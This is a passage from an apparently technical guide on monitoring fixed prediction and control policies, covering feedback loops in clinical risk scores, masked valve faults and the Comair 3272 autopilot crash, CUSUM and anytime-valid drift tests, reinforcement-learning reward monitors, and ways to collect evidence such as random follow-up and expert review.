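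Estimating from similar cases works best near the hospital's threshold. Patients with a predicted risk of 29% go untreated and patients with 31% receive treatment, but the two groups are otherwise similar. If 30% of the first group and 15% of the second suffer an event, the treatment probably halves the risk for patients near the threshold. For patients with a predicted risk of 60%, the nearest untreated patients are 30 points away, and the estimate depends heavily on the curve the analyst uses to extrapolate from them.

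In the variant where clinicians decide, 10% of flagged patients go untreated, so each has a weight of only 10, but the clinicians don't choose them at random. Suppose the 200 patients they leave untreated are ones they correctly recognise as lower risk, with a 20% risk without the drug, and 40 of them suffer an event. If the average untreated risk of all 2,000 is 40%, the remaining 1,800 have an untreated risk of about 42%, which the drug reduces to 21%. A naive comparison would find events in 20% of untreated patients and 21% of treated patients, so a drug that halves the risk would look slightly harmful. Weighting corrects this only if the records contain whatever the clinicians noticed.

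Another option is to ask a question that can be answered from the records. *DOLCE* describes methods that replace "treat nobody" with a small change in the odds of treatment. With 90% of patients treated, the odds are 9 to 1. Halving them would mean treating about 82%, and no record would need a weight above 1.82. This also requires some variation in treatment. Where the software treats every flagged patient automatically, the odds are infinite, and halving them would still mean treating every flagged patient.

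### Predictions that change their own outcomes

When clinicians act on a prediction, they can change the outcome and make the prediction look wrong. Such an action is called an *interfering intervention*. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. If doctors schedule early follow-up appointments for high-risk patients and the appointments work, fewer of those patients return.

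Suppose a model correctly predicts an untreated risk of 40% for 1,000 patients, and treatment halves it. If clinicians treat 90% of them, the expected number of events is

900 × 20% + 100 × 40% = 180 + 40 = 220.

The observed rate is 22%, little more than half of the predicted 40%, so a correct model appears to overestimate the risk badly. If clinicians later treat only 50% of patients, the number of events becomes 100 + 200 = 300, and the rate rises to 30%. A monitor that compares this year's rate with last year's would show a marked deterioration, although neither the model nor the patients had changed.

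Clinicians' habits do change like this. Feng and colleagues cite studies of a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its alerts led clinicians to order a first antibiotic more often and sooner. How readily clinicians responded to an alert depended on their past experience with it, and the researchers expected trust in the system to keep changing.

Retraining on such outcomes can make matters worse. If the hospital refits its model on the 22% without accounting for treatment, the model will predict 22% for these patients next year. The software will then stop flagging them, because 22% is below the 30% threshold. If nobody treats them, their event rate will return to 40%, the next refitted model will flag them again, and the cycle will repeat.

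The distortion affects common performance measures in opposite directions. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the event, and the *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged patients who do not. Feng and colleagues show that if clinicians tend to treat high-risk patients, the first measure comes out too low and the second too high. In the example, the positive predictive value drops from 40% to 22%. Suppose also that the hospital's 8,000 unflagged patients would have 400 events without treatment, a negative predictive value of 95%. If doctors notice 500 patients among them with a risk of 20% and treat them, they prevent 50 events. The negative predictive value then rises to 95.6% because the doctors corrected the model's mistakes.

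In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a monitor that ignored interfering interventions was the fastest to raise an alarm when performance declined in the whole population. This was partly because its measure had already dropped when the algorithm went into use. In other cases it was among the slowest.

Looking only at untreated patients avoids the problem of interventions changing outcomes, but the result depends on how clinicians choose whom to leave untreated. If they leave 100 patients untreated for reasons unrelated to risk, about 40 will have an event, which matches the model's prediction of 40%. If they leave out the patients they consider safest, whose real risk is 25%, the model appears to overestimate by 15 points. The comparison can still be useful over time. The 2022 paper shows that a constant selection bias cancels out, so a rise from 25% to 35% among untreated patients would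 still indicate a rise of 10 points overall. This stops working if clinicians begin to choose differently, for instance because they have started to distrust the model.

A more accurate model can be harder to check in this way. Feng and colleagues note that accuracy makes violations of positivity more likely, because clinicians who trust a model treat nearly everyone it flags. This leaves too few untreated patients to test the model's predictions. A model that also predicts each patient's risk *with* treatment is easier to monitor, because the hospital observes what happens to treated patients. If the model predicts a 20% risk with treatment and 32% of treated patients have an event, something is wrong, whatever their untreated risk.

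### How feedback hides a weakening valve

In industrial control, the controller continuously adjusts its action in response to the outcome, which can hide a fault completely. Suppose the tank from the earlier example loses 50 litres a minute, and a valve must replace this to keep the level steady. A healthy valve delivers 100 litres a minute when fully open, and its flow is proportional to its opening, so the controller keeps it half open. As deposits build up, the valve delivers less at any given opening. The controller opens it further until the level is back on target, so the required opening is 50% divided by the valve's remaining effectiveness.

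| Valve effectiveness | Required opening | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | on target |
| 80% | 62.5% | on target |
| 60% | 83% | on target |
| 50% | 100% | on target, with no reserve |
| 40% | 125% (impossible) | falling |

Someone who watches only the level sees no problem until the valve has lost half its effectiveness, after which control fails quickly. At 40% effectiveness, the fully open valve delivers 40 litres a minute, and 1,000 litres of water drain away in 100 minutes.

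The command signal, the opening that the controller requests, gives much earlier warning. If the valve loses one percentage point of effectiveness a month, it runs out of reserve after 50 months. An alarm set at an opening of 80% would sound after 37 or 38 months, about a year before the level starts to fall. The 2021 survey *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control* relates this kind of fault to a reduced range of control. An operator cannot tell from the tank's level how much of that range is left.

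The command signal also changes with demand. If the plant starts to use 60 litres a minute, a healthy valve will open to 60%, and an engineer could mistake this for wear. With a flow meter, the engineer can distinguish the two by dividing the flow by the opening. This ratio stays at 1 litre a minute per percentage point when demand changes and drops to 0.6 when the valve has lost 40% of its effectiveness.

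Slower recovery is another sign that a valve is worn. In three minutes, an error of 10 centimetres shrinks to about 1.3 centimetres with a healthy valve, but only to 3.4 with one at 60% effectiveness. Researchers use such slowing as a sign that many kinds of system are losing stability, but *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) warns that a controller's constant influence often makes it hard to identify the moment of instability from slowing alone.

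Engineers have known about masking for a long time. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that feedback generally makes a fault harder to detect by weakening its visible effect. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites work on faulty temperature sensors in heating and ventilation systems, where the control loop can hide a fault's signs or make them appear elsewhere. For example, if a room's only thermometer reads too high in winter, the log looks perfect, as it did for the tank with the faulty level sensor, but the heating bill goes down.

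### Comair Flight 3272

On 9 January 1997, a Comair flight from Cincinnati crashed on its approach to Detroit, killing all 29 people on board. The aircraft, an Embraer EMB-120, had gradually collected a thin layer of rough ice on its wings while the autopilot was flying.

According to the FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, the aircraft was in a left turn at 4,000 feet when its bank passed 23 degrees. The autopilot moved the control wheel to the right to stop the roll, but the bank kept increasing. Beyond 45 degrees, the stall warning came on and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft then rolled rapidly to about 140 degrees, and the crew could not recover.

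The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident, and its *Comair Findings* describe an autopilot that appeared to be working normally. The Board concluded that the pilots might not have noticed the gradual loss of performance because the autopilot was handling the descent, turns and changes of speed. If they had been flying by hand, they would probably have felt that holding the left bank took more and more force to the right, and they could have increased their speed. The autopilot applied that force, which corresponds to the valve's opening in the tank, so the pilots did not feel it.

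The NTSB attributed the accident to the FAA's inadequate standards for flight in icing conditions, its failure to ensure that airlines used an approved de-icing procedure, and the lack of adequate minimum speeds. It did not name this masking as the probable cause. The crew's decision to fly slowly in icing conditions with the flaps retracted was a contributing factor. Still, the Board concluded that pilots need to disengage the autopilot in all icing conditions so that they can feel the effect of the ice. It also found that a warning when the aircraft first exceeded the autopilot's bank limit might have given the crew enough time to respond. The X-15's adaptive controller similarly compensated for failed parts, but the Comair autopilot shows that a non-adaptive controller can also hide a problem.

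### Why a steady loop reveals little

A controller that works well keeps the system near one operating point, so its records cover little else. Suppose the tank's valve has been at 50% for a year, delivering 50 litres a minute. These records fit a healthy valve that delivers 1 litre a minute per percentage point of opening. They also fit a worn valve that leaks 25 litres a minute even when closed and adds half a litre a minute per point. Both deliver 50 litres a minute at 50%, so more readings at that setting cannot distinguish them. If demand rises to 80 litres a minute, the healthy valve can meet it by opening to 80%, but the worn one cannot, because it would have to open to 110%.

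Small natural disturbances help somewhat, since the speed of recovery depends on how strongly the valve responds. But the better the controller works, the smaller and shorter these disturbances are, and many cannot be distinguished from the sensor's noise. A plot of valve adjustments against errors in the level gives a straight line with a slope of 0.5, but this slope is the gain that the engineers programmed into the controller. A careless analyst could mistake it for information about the valve. To learn more about the valve, the engineers may have to disturb the system deliberately, for instance by adding a small input such as the one in *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024).

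## Detecting a loss of performance

The hospital's records may not explain a decline in its policy's results, but they can reveal one. How soon they do so depends on five decisions, which the team should make in order and before it sees the data:

1. Choose the quantity to watch.
2. Set the reference period, which defines normal performance.
3. Decide how large a change is tolerable.
4. Choose a sequential test, meaning a test designed for data that keep arriving.
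5. Settle how many false alarms to accept in return for a shorter *detection delay*, the time or number of cases between a real change and the alarm.

A team that decides afterwards can find a change in almost any set of records, or explain one away.

### What to watch

| Quantity | Available | A change may mean | It can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as age or blood results | at once | different patients, or a new laboratory instrument | a drug that stops working |
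| Actions, such as the share of patients flagged | at once | changed inputs, or a software fault | wrong choices made at the usual rate |
| Overrides by clinicians | within hours | visible errors, or a loss of trust | errors that clinicians overlook |
| Calibration | after the outcome | predicted risks that are too high or too low | errors that cancel out between groups |
| Outcomes | after the outcome | better or worse results | the reason for the change |
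| Near misses | usually within days | a shrinking safety margin | dangers that give no warning |

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) separates detecting shifts in patient data from monitoring performance. Monitoring performance requires knowing what happened to each patient, and this information is often late, expensive or missing.

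A hospital will want to watch several of these quantities, but each chart adds false alarms. Six charts that each give one false alarm a year will together give about six.

### The reference period and the tolerable change

The reference period has to be long enough for a precise estimate. The standard error of a 20% event rate is 4 percentage points with 100 treated patients and 0.9 with 2,000. If infections peak every winter, the period should also cover a full year.

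The reference should then stay fixed. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods for detecting drift often compare new data with the average of all data so far. If the event rate is 20% in the first 1,000 patients and 30% in the next 1,000, that average is 25%, so the comparison shows a rise of 5 percentage points instead of 10.

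Doctors should set the tolerable change, because it depends on how much harm the hospital can accept while it waits for an alarm. Suppose they want to know quickly if the event rate among treated patients reaches 30%, which would mean 200 extra events a year. Franck and colleagues mention earlier work that looked for a doubling of the odds, which would raise a 20% event rate to 33%.

### Why repeated significance tests cause false alarms

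An ordinary significance test at the 5% level, run once on a number of patients chosen beforehand, has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If the hospital tests each month's patients separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With weekly tests it is 93%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that a team that checks calibration daily in this way will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year.

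The problem is milder, but still present, if each test uses all the data so far, because successive tests share most of their patients. In *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), ten tests at the 5% level produced a false alarm in 21% of simulations. Dividing the 5% equally among ten planned tests reduced this to 3%.

That remedy requires the team to know the number of looks in advance. If monitoring has no planned end, the team can give look number *t* a significance level of 5%/(*t*(*t* + 1)), since these levels never add up to more than 5%. The first look has a level of 2.5%, but the tenth has only 0.045%, so later looks need much stronger evidence.

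### A CUSUM for the treated patients

A *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, adds up evidence for a particular change and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. For the hospital, the running total after patient *t* is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t).

The weight W_t compares the probability of the patient's outcome at an event rate of 30% with its probability at 20%:

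- an event adds ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.405;
- a patient without an event adds ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.134.

The total starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 4. A first event raises the total to 0.405, a patient without an event then lowers it to 0.272, and another event raises it to 0.677. Ten events in a row would set off the alarm, though the total usually rises more slowly.

At the normal rate of 20%, the average weight is 0.2 × 0.405 − 0.8 × 0.134 = −0.0257, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At 30% the average is +0.0282, so the total tends to rise. Without the floor at zero, 1,000 patients at the normal rate would lower the total to about −26, and a later rise to 30% would take more than 1,000 patients to detect.

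The standard Wald approximation gives the average delay and the average interval between false alarms for a threshold *h*:

delay ≈ (h + e^(−h) − 1) / 0.0282

false-alarm interval ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / 0.0257.

With *h* = 4, the delay is about 107 patients (3.018/0.0282). At 2,000 patients a year, that is just under three weeks, during which the hospital should expect about 11 excess events. A false alarm occurs about every 1,930 patients (49.6/0.0257), or roughly once a year.

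The approximation assumes that outcomes are independent and that the total lands exactly on the threshold, but an event usually carries the total slightly past it. Correcting for this overshoot raises the two figures to roughly 115 and 2,450 patients. The delay is calculated for the worst case, in which the total is at zero when the change occurs.

These are averages, and single runs vary a lot. If false alarms occur once per 1,930 patients on average, the chance of at least one in a year is about 65%.

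### Choosing the threshold

The team can trade false alarms against delay by moving the threshold. The table uses the same approximation.

| Threshold | Average delay after a rise to 30% | Excess events | Average interval between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73 patients | 7 | 625 patients (4 months) |
| 4 | 107 patients | 11 | 1,930 patients (1 year) |
| 5 | 142 patients | 14 | 5,530 patients (almost 3 years) |
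| 6 | 178 patients | 18 | 15,400 patients (almost 8 years) |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 allows about three more events before each real change is detected, but makes false alarms almost three times as rare. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work an investigation takes and how serious the events are. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical risk models, tried three CUSUM thresholds in 48 runs and recommended none of them as a default. The strictest produced no false alarms, but *KAISEN* cautions that such a monitor may leave a degraded model in use for a long time.

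The delay also depends on the size of the change. A chart designed to detect a rise to 30% would detect a rise to 40% after about 44 patients, but would take about 280 to detect a rise to 25%. An error in the reference rate affects how often the chart gives false alarms. If the normal rate were really 22% instead of 20%, there would be one about every 750 patients.

### Late and missing outcomes

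Suppose the hospital learns the outcome of only one treated patient in five, and the chance of learning an outcome does not depend on whether the patient had an event. The chart still needs about 107 recorded outcomes, so the average delay grows fivefold to 535 patients, or about 14 weeks. The expected number of excess events rises from 11 to 54.

False alarms also occur a fifth as often, so the team can lower the threshold. Lowering it to 2.6 brings false alarms back to about one a year and reduces the delay to about 300 patients, with 30 excess events. That is still almost three times as many excess events as the hospital would expect with complete records.

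Outcomes may also be complete but late. If the hospital must wait 30 days to learn whether a patient stayed free of infection, it treats another 164 patients in the meantime. The total delay is then about 271 patients, with 27 excess events, and changing the test cannot remove the 30-day wait.

### Input alarms and outcome alarms

Inputs are available immediately for all 10,000 patients, so alarms based on them can be very fast. Suppose the share of patients over 85 rises from 5% to 25%. A CUSUM designed for this change, with a threshold of 8, would detect it after about 31 patients, or just over a day. It would give a false alarm only about once every two years.

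However, the hospital could not tell from the alarm whether anyone had come to harm, because inputs can shift harmlessly. An input monitor could also raise no alarm while drug resistance increased the number of events.

An outcome alarm takes weeks to trigger, but it is based on the harm the hospital wants to prevent. The hospital can use both outcome and input alarms. For example, an input alarm could prompt a physician to review the new patients' records while the outcome chart continues to run.

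### Taking each patient's risk into account

The simple chart treats all patients alike, so it would also raise an alarm if the hospital admitted sicker patients whose risk the model predicted correctly. Franck and colleagues avoid this by weighting each patient according to the predicted risk. If the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds, an event in a patient with a predicted risk of 20% adds ln(0.333/0.2) = 0.51. An event in a patient with a 60% risk adds only ln(0.75/0.6) = 0.22, because it was less surprising.

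The method needs only predictions and outcomes, so the hospital can use it without access to the model's inner workings. For treated patients, however, the predictions must be of their risk *with* treatment.

Because the mix of patients changes, a constant threshold would produce more false alarms at some times than at others. Franck and colleagues therefore recalculate the threshold at every step. They simulate thousands of outcomes that agree with the current predictions and set the threshold so that a chosen fraction of the simulated totals exceeds it.

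In simulations with one prediction at a time and a limit of 0.5%, the chart ran for an average of 234 predictions before a false alarm. When the odds doubled, it took an average of 37 predictions to raise an alarm. A tenth of these runs took 8 or fewer, and another tenth took 76 or more.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

Every CUSUM eventually gives a false alarm. An *anytime-valid* test limits the probability of ever giving one, even if people check the data after every patient and stop whenever they like.

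Such a test can work like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets on each treated patient that the event rate has risen to 30%. An event multiplies her money by 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, and a patient without an event multiplies it by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. If the rate is still 20%, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1.

The bets are then fair, so by a theorem called Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. If the hospital raises an alarm at 20 euros, its lifetime risk of a false alarm is at most 5%.

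The CUSUM tracks the logarithm of the same money, but with a floor at zero, which is equivalent to topping the gambler up to 1 euro whenever she has less. The top-ups let her react quickly to a late change, but they break the lifetime guarantee.

Farran keeps the guarantee by dividing the initial euro among gamblers who start at different times. The first receives 1/2, the second 1/6, and number *k* receives 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)). If the hospital did this and the rate rose at patient 1,000, the gambler who started then would begin with about a millionth of a euro. She would have to multiply it by about 20 million, which would take roughly 600 patients. The CUSUM takes 107, so protecting against false alarms for all time can delay detection by many events.

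Farran's monitor, PITMonitor, looks for any lasting change in calibration instead of a specific rise. It finds where each outcome falls within the model's predicted distribution and ranks that position among the earlier ones. Every rank is equally likely as long as nothing changes, so the monitor tests for a change by betting that the ranks will cluster.

Farran tested the method on 10,000 simulated data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. It gave a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the input range and then spread. Another method, ADWIN, had average delays of 27, 27 and 115 observations and gave fewer false alarms, but it has no guarantee for longer streams.

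Four of the seven rival methods gave false alarms in more than 90% of streams at their default settings. One of them was the Page–Hinkley test, which Franck and colleagues describe as a CUSUM under another name. A team that installs a standard monitor without choosing the threshold for its own data may therefore get false alarms.

PITMonitor also raises an alarm when calibration improves, so someone has to check after each alarm whether calibration got better or worse. A long stable period before a change can slow detection.

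### Which mortgages, not how many

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applies anytime-valid tests to models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, so early repayments exceed the prediction. A model may still correctly identify which borrowers are more likely to repay early.

Suppose one loan has three times the predicted odds of being repaid this month as another, and exactly one of the two is repaid. If the predictions are right, the probability that it is the loan with the higher odds is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. If lower interest rates double the odds for both loans, the probability is still 75%. Xu extends this calculation to whole portfolios. The test takes the number of repayments in a month as given and checks only which loans were repaid, while a separate test monitors the number of repayments.

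Xu compared a model fixed since 2015 with one retrained every January, on US loan data from January 2016 to August 2025. The test of the number raised an alarm in January 2018 for both models. The main test of the scores, which checked for a decline beyond a preset tolerance, never raised an alarm for either model. A more sensitive test detected a decline in the fixed model's scores in April 2018. In simulations with no change, that test gave a false alarm in only about 2% of runs for the fixed model, so the decline was probably real but within tolerance.

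In August 2019, the sensitive test detected a change in the opposite direction for the retrained model, whose scores had become more strongly related to repayment.

Xu also examined the AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks cases. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case with an event higher than one without. Random variation and changes in the portfolio reproduced about 70% of the monthly variance in the retrained model's AUC over the same period, with a wide margin of error (48% to 100%). A falling AUC is therefore weak evidence that a model has deteriorated.

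### Checking a comparison between policies

Continuous checking also causes problems when comparing two policies. Bongers, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, gives the example of someone who studies a friend's game records to see whether another strategy would do better. If the result is unclear, they may want to collect more games and check again, but ordinary confidence intervals are not designed for repeated checks. A *confidence sequence* is, because it has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the true value at every sample size at once.

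Bongers and two colleagues have derived confidence sequences for reinforcement learning, in work still in progress. Their guarantee is approximate and relies on large samples. The method also requires positivity, which is harder to satisfy in long runs. For example, two policies that agree with probability 0.9 at each step agree on all 50 steps of a run only about 0.5% of the time.

### When clinicians act on the predictions

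Interfering interventions also complicate the monitoring of a risk score, since treatment prevents some of the predicted events. The 2022 study by Feng and colleagues monitors only patients who received no extra treatment and adapts the CUSUM to them. In the simplest form, each patient contributes the outcome minus the predicted risk. If the predicted risk is 40%, an event adds 0.6 and no event subtracts 0.4. The method adds up these differences from every possible starting date and takes the total furthest from zero. Like the method of Franck and colleagues, it uses simulated outcomes to set the alarm limit.

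The method is valid under either of two conditions:

- *Conditional exchangeability*: among patients with the same predicted risk and the same relevant recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to the risk without treatment.
- *Time-constant selection bias*: untreated patients may differ in risk from all patients with the same prediction, but only by a constant amount.

Under the second condition, the test must measure changes in percentage points, because a constant difference in risk does not cancel out on the log-odds scale. The team also needs enough patients at the start to estimate normal performance. In simulations with few initial patients, the false alarm rate exceeded the chosen level.

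Feng and colleagues also simulated clinicians who trusted the model too much, treating nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. Their overtrust had little effect on the delay when the risk changed for both low-risk and high-risk patients. But when the change was greatest among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later, because almost none of those patients remained in the untreated group.

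A change in the clinicians' behaviour can have a similar effect. In the worst simulated case, they began to rely more on unrecorded information just as the model deteriorated, and the probability of detecting the decline fell by 30%.

### A calculator for nausea after surgery

Feng and colleagues tested the method on past records from a hospital in San Francisco. They used a model that predicted which patients would have nausea or vomiting after surgery, and counted patients as treated if they received at least two drugs against these symptoms. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 and then locked it. They began monitoring in mid-December 2019 and accepted a 20% probability of a false alarm.

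The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had started in May. The department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the COVID-19 pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The alarm could not show which of these had caused the change.

In a second test, the researchers retrained the model after every 10 observations. Its AUC had dropped to 0.59 early in the pandemic and recovered to 0.63, and the monitor detected no loss of calibration.

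This result is weaker evidence for retraining than it appears. Monitoring of the retrained model began only in October 2020, about five months after the suspected change, so the test could not show whether the model had stayed calibrated when conditions first shifted. An AUC of 0.63 is also modest, since random scores would give 0.5. Because the false-alarm probability was set at one in five, the locked model's alarm is only moderate evidence of a real change, though the timing makes one plausible.

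### Falling rewards in a fixed agent

The charts for the hospital assume that one patient's outcome does not affect the next. But a robot's stumble can reduce its rewards for the next hundred steps, and a simple CUSUM could count that one stumble as a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) presents a test for detecting a decline in the rewards of a fixed agent that repeats a task in separate runs, called episodes. The test uses earlier episodes to estimate the average reward at each step, how much rewards vary at that step, and how rewards at different steps are related. It then gives most weight to the steps where rewards are normally steady.

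Suppose an episode has two steps whose rewards are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the mean reward at each step falls by 1. The mean of the ordinary sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the drop is hard to detect. If the second step gets a hundredth of the first step's weight, the mean of the weighted sum falls by 1.01 and its standard deviation is about 1. Relative to the standard deviation, this drop is about five times as large, so the test needs about one twenty-fifth as many episodes.

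To control false alarms, Greenberg and Mannor draw whole episodes at random from the earlier records, which preserves the relations between the steps within each episode. They join these episodes into long artificial sequences that contain no change in performance. They then run the test on these sequences and set the threshold so that the test gives a false alarm in 5% of them.

The experiments used simulations of a pendulum, a running animal and a walking person. When the penalty for control forces increased, the new tests always detected the decline in performance, usually within a few episodes. An ordinary test of the average reward missed the decline on the pendulum even when the penalty had tripled. The false alarm rate stayed close to 5% per 30 or 50 episodes.

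The weighting can backfire if the steadiest rewards rise slightly while others fall, as happened when the researchers lengthened the pendulum. They therefore also ran a combination of tests that included the ordinary average. The combination was sometimes slower than the best single test, but it worked for every change they tried.

The method needs many comparable episodes from before the change. The main experiments used 3,000 to 10,000, although 300 gave reasonable results in one task. An autopilot might have that many flights on record, but a chemical plant that runs continuously has no obvious episodes.

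### Predicting danger within a single run

A monitor that needs data from several episodes cannot help prevent an aircraft crash in the current one. Some monitors are therefore designed to predict a failure during the episode in which it will occur.

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) monitors an agent through its Q-values, which estimate the total future reward for each action in the current situation. It rounds these values so that similar situations fall into the same group. With a step of 0.5, for instance, 1.2 and 1.4 fall into one group and 1.6 into the next. A separate machine-learning model, trained on test runs labelled safe or unsafe, learns which groups tend to precede a violation.

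At every step of a new run, the monitor estimates the probability of a violation, with a confidence interval. The team can raise the alarm when the upper end of the interval crosses a limit, which gives earlier warnings, or wait until the lower end crosses it, which gives fewer false alarms. On three standard test problems, the monitor predicted violations about halfway through the run with few false alarms.

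The monitor works only for agents that choose from a discrete set of actions and always make the same choice in the same situation. It also has to learn from unsafe runs, which for an aircraft would have to come from a simulator. If conditions in service differ from those in the simulator, the monitor may become unreliable at the same time as the policy.

In *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) estimate an agent's *safety margin*, the number of random actions it can probably take from a given moment without losing more than a set amount of reward. In a simulator, they replace the agent's next few actions with random ones and record how much reward it loses on average. This is too slow to do during a run, so they relate the losses to a quantity that is available immediately, such as the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. They then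 build a table that converts this quantity into a safety margin.

Two agents played BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player's ship can be destroyed. At one setting, the first agent's margin averaged 4.7 random actions, but only 2.0 one step before the ship was destroyed. For the second agent, the margin fell from 9.2 to 2.5.

An alarm that sounded in the 5% of moments that seemed most critical would sound at the last step before only 22% of the first agent's losses and 47% of the second's. A human supervisor would have to respond to about 50 alarms in a run of 1,000 steps.

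## Collecting the evidence that a fixed policy does not produce

An alarm can show that the hospital's results have changed, but the hospital's records still contain no flagged patients who went untreated. A fixed policy never tries an alternative and does not check for outcomes missing from the records. Somebody has to plan how to collect this evidence, and people seldom do. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 literature review, also finds little direct evidence on monitoring in live clinical use.

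The table lists the main methods roughly in order of the risk they add.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up of a random sample | how many events or high-risk patients the records miss | whether another action would have helped |
| Expert review | whether specialists agree with the decisions | whether the specialists are right |
| Fixed test cases | whether the software still gives the outputs it gave when approved | whether those outputs suit today's patients |
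| Silent comparison | how often an alternative would decide differently, and for whom | what the alternative would have achieved |
| Threshold comparison | the effect of treatment near the threshold | the effect on everyone else |
| Probing signals | how equipment responds near its present setting | how it responds at other settings |
| Randomisation | which option is better on average for the participants | the effect on people outside the trial |

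Only probing and randomisation change what the system does. The other methods mostly cost staff time, though some patients may need an extra examination.

### Following up a random sample

Suppose a physician examines 200 of the hospital's 8,000 unflagged patients, chosen at random, and finds that 10 are at high risk. The score then misses an estimated 400 high-risk patients a year, or 5% of those unflagged, with a 95% confidence interval from about 190 to 720 patients.

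The hospital can examine a larger share of the patients it worries about, as long as the analyst weights the results to correct for this. Suppose the physician examines 100 of the 1,000 unflagged patients with the highest scores and 100 of the other 7,000, and finds 15 and 2 high-risk patients. Each patient examined in the first group represents 10 people and each in the second represents 70, so the estimate is 15 × 10 + 2 × 70 = 290 high-risk patients. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 17 out of 200, or 680 in 8,000, more than twice the weighted estimate.

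Flagged patients need follow-up too. If the true infection rate is 20% and a quarter of the patients who develop an infection go to another hospital, the records will show a rate of 15%. Phoning 200 randomly chosen treated patients would reveal about 10 infections missing from the records.

Feedback that doctors volunteer is a poor substitute for a random sample. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs AI models on medical images in several Canadian hospitals. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 638 ratings covered 14.9% of the models' reports over 13 weeks, and 78.1% of the ratings were positive. But clinicians look more often at cases that the software flags or that they disagree with, so the ratings are a biased measure of accuracy. If each rating concerned a different report, the approval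 rate for all reports could be anywhere from about 12% to 97%. Rating every report in a random sample of 200 would narrow the range to about 6 percentage points either side of the estimate.

### Expert review

Experts can judge whether a decision was reasonable, but how a team selects and presents cases affects the result. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI programs that grade medical text written by other programs, but much of its advice also applies to a risk score. Reviewers should see a random sample of cases that the program did not flag. They should also see some cases where the program and the clinicians agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

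Reviewers should not know the program's verdict. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammogram study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

A high rate of agreement can hide serious failures. In a hypothetical example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, a program agrees with clinicians on 95 of 100 medical notes but misses all five unsafe ones. The team should therefore report missed problems separately from the agreement rate.

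Experts also disagree with one another. In a review of 124 urology consultations, three urologists using the same guidelines reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. The number of reviewers therefore matters as well as the number of cases. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulated study of agreement between doctors and AI, had only four readers at each of two sites, too few to estimate precisely how much readers differ.

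Software can help choose cases for review. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes a monitor that compares the output of a model for detecting brain bleeds with the outputs of five independent models and uses disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. But the monitor would not select a case in which all six models made the same error, which may happen, so the hospital still needs a random sample.

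Even unanimous experts can be wrong about a treatment's effect. A panel of heart specialists in the 1980s would probably have approved the drugs that the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial later found to be deadly.

### Fixed test cases

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) compares the monitoring of medical AI to routine quality control of imaging equipment. A simple version for a locked risk score is to run the same 50 invented patients through the software every week. If the outputs ever change, somebody has altered the software, its settings or its connections.

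The test covers only the steps its cases pass through. If the 50 patients are stored as numbers, they bypass the laboratory, so the test would not detect a new analyser that reads one blood marker too high. Sending a reference blood sample through the analyser would detect the error.

Because the cases stay the same, they can't show whether the score works for current patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing new cases alongside the fixed ones.

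### Silent comparison

A team can run an alternative policy silently beside the fixed one, both before a release and throughout the fixed policy's service. Suppose the alternative would leave untreated 60 of the 2,000 patients the hospital flags each year, and agrees with the fixed policy on everyone else. The choice between the policies then affects only those 60 patients, so a trial on all 2,000 would be wasteful.

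As in a silent test before release, the comparison cannot show whether the 60 needed the treatment.

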